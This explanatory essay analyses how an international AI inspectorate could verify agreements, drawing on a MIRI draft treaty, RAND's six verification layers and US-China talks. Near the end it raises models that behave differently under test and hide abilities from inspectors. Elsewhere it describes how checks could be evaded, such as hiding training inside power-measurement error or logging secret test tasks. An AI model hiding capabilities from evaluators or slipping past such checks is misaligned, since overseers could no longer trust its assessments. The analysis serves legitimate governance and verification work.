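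The panel's findings suggest that an inspectorate would have to borrow heavily from member states. Most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That leaves 10% for all other countries. Many developing countries depend on AI that they cannot build, inspect or audit, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026). The panel plans a fuller report in 2027.

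In September 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with serious AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report incidents. He suggested technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

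On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but its *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) and HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) give the same account of his speech. Bessent described only an expectation. Such an exchange could also be limited to how each government designs its tests, without sharing test tasks or giving the other access to closed models.

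Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the two presidents agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has announced a joint test. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include an inspectorate.

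### Who would supply the inspectors and devices

Researchers took some time to address who would control an AI inspectorate. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, left for future work how to balance worldwide representation with the interests of the leading AI countries. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) focused on technique, describing ten ways to detect violations and an example of how to evade each.

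Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that assigns control in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The institute wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be done safely. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit.

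An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement and appoint the Director-General of a technical body that would do the daily work. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. A training run in the range that needs approval could start only after an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had both agreed in writing.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, concentrate on how states could check each other. Suppose a data centre declares which models, data and code it has run. Inspectors need to know that the declaration is true and that no other data centre is hidden somewhere. The researchers describe six layers of checks:

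- security features inside the chips, which could record what each chip has done;
- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration;
- sensors that measure quantities such as electrical power, combined with secure chips that repeat part of the declared work to see if the results match;
- programmes for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

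The two plans would draw on different suppliers:

| What inspectors need | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Limits on computing, plus evaluations of medium-sized models | Whatever tests the agreed rules require |
| Model access | Training code and data, and copies of the model on request | Confidential analysis of declared models, data and code |
| People | American and Chinese inspectors and auditors, and the technical body's staff | Whistleblowers and interviewed employees |
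| Devices | Cameras, power measurements and chip features chosen by the technical body | Chip features, taps and sensors, some of which both sides would vet |
| Intelligence | National agencies help find undeclared chips | National agencies provide one of six layers |

Scher and colleagues do not try to make their agency independent of the United States and China, which would each carry out their own verification in parallel. The technical body would take over only the work that has to be done centrally. A Chinese official who distrusted the agency could ask a Chinese inspector, but an official from Brazil or Japan would have to rely on the agency and the two powers unless their country joined the Council.

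The draft compares the Council with the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board has 35 members and can outvote any one of them. The Council would start with two members, and both would have to agree to any new decision. It would also approve challenge inspections, which are visits to check suspected cheating. If the same voting rule covered these visits, either member could block an inspection of its own data centres.

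Baker and colleagues want six checks that are "independent" in a technical sense: they work in largely separate ways, so someone who defeats one still has to defeat the others. This would protect well against a cheating data centre operator but less well against a supplier, because a company that made both the chips and the network taps could put a flaw in each.

### What one supplier could do

An agency with less political support than either plan assumes might begin with tests, models and information from one country, probably the United States. That country could influence the agency's conclusions by choosing what to supply, even if every test it supplied was accurate.

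Suppose the agency scores two models from 0 to 100 on two risks, where a higher score means more risk. Model A scores 80 for help with cyberattacks and 40 for manipulating people. Model B scores 50 and 75. To get one number for each model, the agency has to decide how much each risk counts:

| Weight on cyber and manipulation | Model A | Model B | Which looks riskier |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 70% and 30% | 68 | 57.5 | A |
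| 50% and 50% | 60 | 62.5 | B |
| 30% and 70% | 52 | 67.5 | B |

The ranking changes when cyber risk counts for about 54% of the total. If a company in the supplying country had made model B, that country's government could propose the first set of weights and defend them sincerely, since cyberattacks are a serious danger. It could get the same result less openly by supplying 70 cyber tasks and 30 manipulation tasks and letting the agency take a simple average.

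The agency could avoid much of this problem by not combining the scores. If it looked more closely at any model that scored 70 or more on either risk, it would examine both A and B. But somebody would still have to choose 70, and decide that 70 on one scale is as worrying as 70 on the other. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors may be able to prove that a model scored below an agreed limit without knowing whether the limit keeps anyone safe.

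Errors in a single supplier's tests could go unnoticed for a long time. If the answer key to a 100-task test is wrong on ten tasks, a model that solves everything correctly will score 90%, and a treaty's special rules for models scoring above 92% would never apply to it. The agency in this example has no second team to write its own answers, which would probably reveal the errors.

The hardware has few suppliers too. According to Scher and colleagues, the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. If inspectors relied on records kept by the chips, Nvidia would supply both the equipment under inspection and the instrument used to measure it. Operators of a Chinese data centre might suspect that American spies had a hidden way to read their work. China's government might also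 suspect that operators of an American data centre could turn the recording off.

A government can withdraw access to closed models quickly, as the United States did in June 2026 when it ordered foreigners cut off from two of Anthropic's models. An agency would still have its copies of the tests, but no models to run them on. The two-power treaty would have a similar weakness. If China recalled its inspectors, nobody could lawfully start a training run above 10²² operations, because each run needs a Chinese signature. Either China or the United States could use the threat of a recall in an unrelated dispute.

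Leaks could be more damaging than in nuclear inspection. If the agency found a series of prompts that bypassed a foreign model's safety training, anyone who obtained them could use them to attack the model's users. A supplier that learned of the prompts first could warn its own citizens, exploit the prompts, or both.

The draft treaty would require the technical body to pass information about declared training runs to the United States and China so that they could do their own checks. A Japanese company would therefore have to show its training code to representatives of the two countries where its largest competitors are based. Inspectors could not carry storage devices or data out of the building, and the body would log who looked at sensitive data. But an engineer who understands a new training method could still remember it. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive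 information but think the danger from superintelligence justifies the risk.

### Testing the remedies

An agency could ask rival states to write its tests. American specialists would have good reason to look for weaknesses in Chinese models, and Chinese specialists in American ones, so each would find problems that the other might prefer to ignore. This approach would duplicate work and lead to long arguments over weights. The agency would also need a third group to judge whether each side's tasks were fair, since both sides could write tasks that suited their own models.

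Rivals' tests may also leave out the same subjects. If the agency simply combined CAISI's tests with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's, for example, it would have no tests covering false claims by the US government. Specialists from other countries would have to supply the missing tests, and most countries have few such specialists.

A secret set of tasks, written by the agency's own staff, would stop suppliers from coaching their companies. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record the tasks the model is given. If the agency drew 100 tasks at random from a pool of 1,000 for each test, the developer would have seen 10% of the pool after one test and about 65% after ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The agency would have to keep paying experts to write new tasks. Outsiders also could not check secret tasks for mistakes, and former staff would remember some of them.

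The agency could keep its questions private by running the models on its own computers. It would not need a supercomputer, because running a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, at about $500,000 in 2025. The agency would need many more for long tests of the largest models, and it would have to replace them every few years. It would also have to hold the models' weights, which would make its computers a target for intelligence services and give developers a good argument for refusing to hand the weights over.

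Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides can physically guard. A cluster in a neutral country, guarded jointly by Americans and Chinese, would be harder for either side to tamper with alone, but the chips would still come from the same few manufacturers.

With a legal right of access, the agency would no longer depend on invitations. Governments would have to write that right into national law, because a treaty between states does not by itself give inspectors access to a company's computers. Companies would ask for compensation or limits on what inspectors could see. A right to test declared models would not help inspectors find undeclared ones, and a powerful state could still break the treaty. Iran's safeguards agreement gives the IAEA a legal right to inspect, but Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed facilities.

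Taps and sensors that both sides can inspect would help most with mutual suspicion. The Trilateral Initiative's information barrier faced a similar problem, because the host and the inspector both had to trust one device. Some versions could work in existing data centres, so governments would not have to wait for new chips. But engineers have yet to build and test many of these technologies, and the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware. Taking a device apart would also show both sides how to defeat it.

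The sensors would also have to be very accurate. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours, which is less than 4% of a 30-day month. If inspectors could use the power readings to account for a month's work only to within 5%, the operator could hide a banned training run inside the margin of error. Inspectors would need the network taps, or reruns of the declared work, to catch it.

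Assessed funding would stop donors from choosing which tests the agency developed. But the draft treaty would assess only members of the Council, at first just two countries, so at least one of them would owe half or more of the bill. The IAEA already suffers when the United States pays late. An agency that charged all its members would be less vulnerable to one country paying late, though governments without advanced AI companies would ask why they should pay to inspect American and Chinese ones.

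The agency could also adopt a rule that it may open an inquiry because of a government's tip but may never decide the inquiry on the tip alone. As an invented example, suppose it receives 100 tips, of which 20 are true. If it made an accusation on every tip, it would accuse 80 innocent parties. If it instead relied on its own inquiries, and these confirmed 80% of the true tips and wrongly confirmed 5% of the false ones, it would make 20 accusations, 16 of them correct, and miss four real violations. Any such rule would reduce false accusations but let some cheating go undetected.

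Under the rule, a government can still choose whom the agency investigates by sending tips about its rivals and none about its friends. Following the rule also takes time. A week-long inquiry could begin during a banned training run and end several days after the developer had copied the finished model elsewhere.

### How AI differs from nuclear material

An AI inspectorate could turn to far fewer outside laboratories than the IAEA can, because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It could find good computer scientists in neutral countries, but few of them would have worked on a leading model. But with so few developers, inspectors would also have few places to watch.

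Software, unlike uranium, is easy to copy, which helps an inspectorate in some ways. If a supplier of tests stopped cooperating, the agency could keep its copies of the tests, whereas a national laboratory that left the IAEA's network would take its machines with it. But nuclear accounting detects stolen plutonium because the store holds less than the records show, and this method is useless for models because copying one leaves the original in place. This is one reason why both plans count chips and computing instead of models.

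Counting chips works only while developers need a lot of them. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If that continued, the computing needed for a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would fall below 10²² in about four years and two months. A developer could then train it without telling anyone, unless the agency had lowered its limits. The draft would restrict research into better training methods to slow this trend, and the technical body could change the limits. Its urgent changes would lapse after 30 days unless both Council members approved them. The IAEA does not have this problem with uranium, because uranium's physical properties do not change.

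Tests also become outdated. Inspectors learn little about which model is more dangerous from a test that every model passes or every model fails. The agency would need a steady supply of harder tasks from the few people able to write them, many of whom work for the companies under inspection.

Nuclear inspectors already visit plants run by companies. But governments built the first reactors and bombs, and their laboratories still have more expertise in weapons than any company does. In AI, companies employ the leading specialists and own the best models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. An AI inspectorate would recruit from this small group, and some of its staff would later return to the companies. An inspector who hoped to return to a company might go easy on it, much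 as an expert on loan to the IAEA might be influenced by the prospect of a promotion at home.

A model might also behave differently when tested. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, The Standard reports. A model that recognised a familiar test might hide an ability inspectors were looking for. This risk would be greater for an agency with only one country's tests, because the developer could have trained the model on similar ones.

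### Is dependence better than delay?

An inspectorate that waited for its own laboratories, chips and experts might never open. One argument for starting with borrowed help is that some countries cannot test advanced models at all. For them, an American test with known weaknesses would be better than a company's own public statements. They could read how the test worked, ask a second country to repeat it on a model with published weights, and ignore the parts they distrusted.

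*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes a related case for imperfect checks. The main threat it considers is a rich and determined state that wants to cheat. It says that many of the available methods would not stop such a state on their own, but that they could be effective together. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them while engineers work on the taps and sensors.

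Delay also creates problems that the IAEA did not face to the same degree. Companies keep buying chips, and each new data centre is another place to find and monitor. Scher and colleagues add that inspectors can more easily check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Once a model can do much of the research for its successor, the agency would have to watch what people use it for, which would be far more intrusive. The researchers want a halt before then, which gives them a strong reason to prefer an early agreement. But delay would make weaker agreements harder to verify too, since an uncounted chip is harder to find later.

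The objection is that early dependence can become permanent. If the agency's first five years of results all come from American tests, switching to other tests would make the old and new scores hard to compare, which would give staff a good technical reason not to switch. An international label could also make one country's tests look more neutral than they are. Governments that would question a score published by CAISI might accept the same score from an international body without asking who wrote the test.

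Borrowed tests seem acceptable at first, because the agency could copy them, publish some and replace them later. Borrowed access to models is riskier, since the supplier can end it in a day. Borrowed intelligence is the hardest to check, and Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in checking it among its disadvantages. An agency that had to start small could therefore begin with models whose weights anyone can download, which it could test without permission. It would learn less about the most dangerous models this way, because developers usually don't release their weights.

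The agency would have the most bargaining power before it depended on any supplier. It could then ask each one for a permanent copy of every test, the right to have a rival country examine the tests, and several months' notice before any withdrawal. A government that wanted its tests to become the international standard would have a reason to agree. A government would probably refuse to give the same notice before cutting off access to its companies' best models, and the agency would then know that it needed a second source of access.
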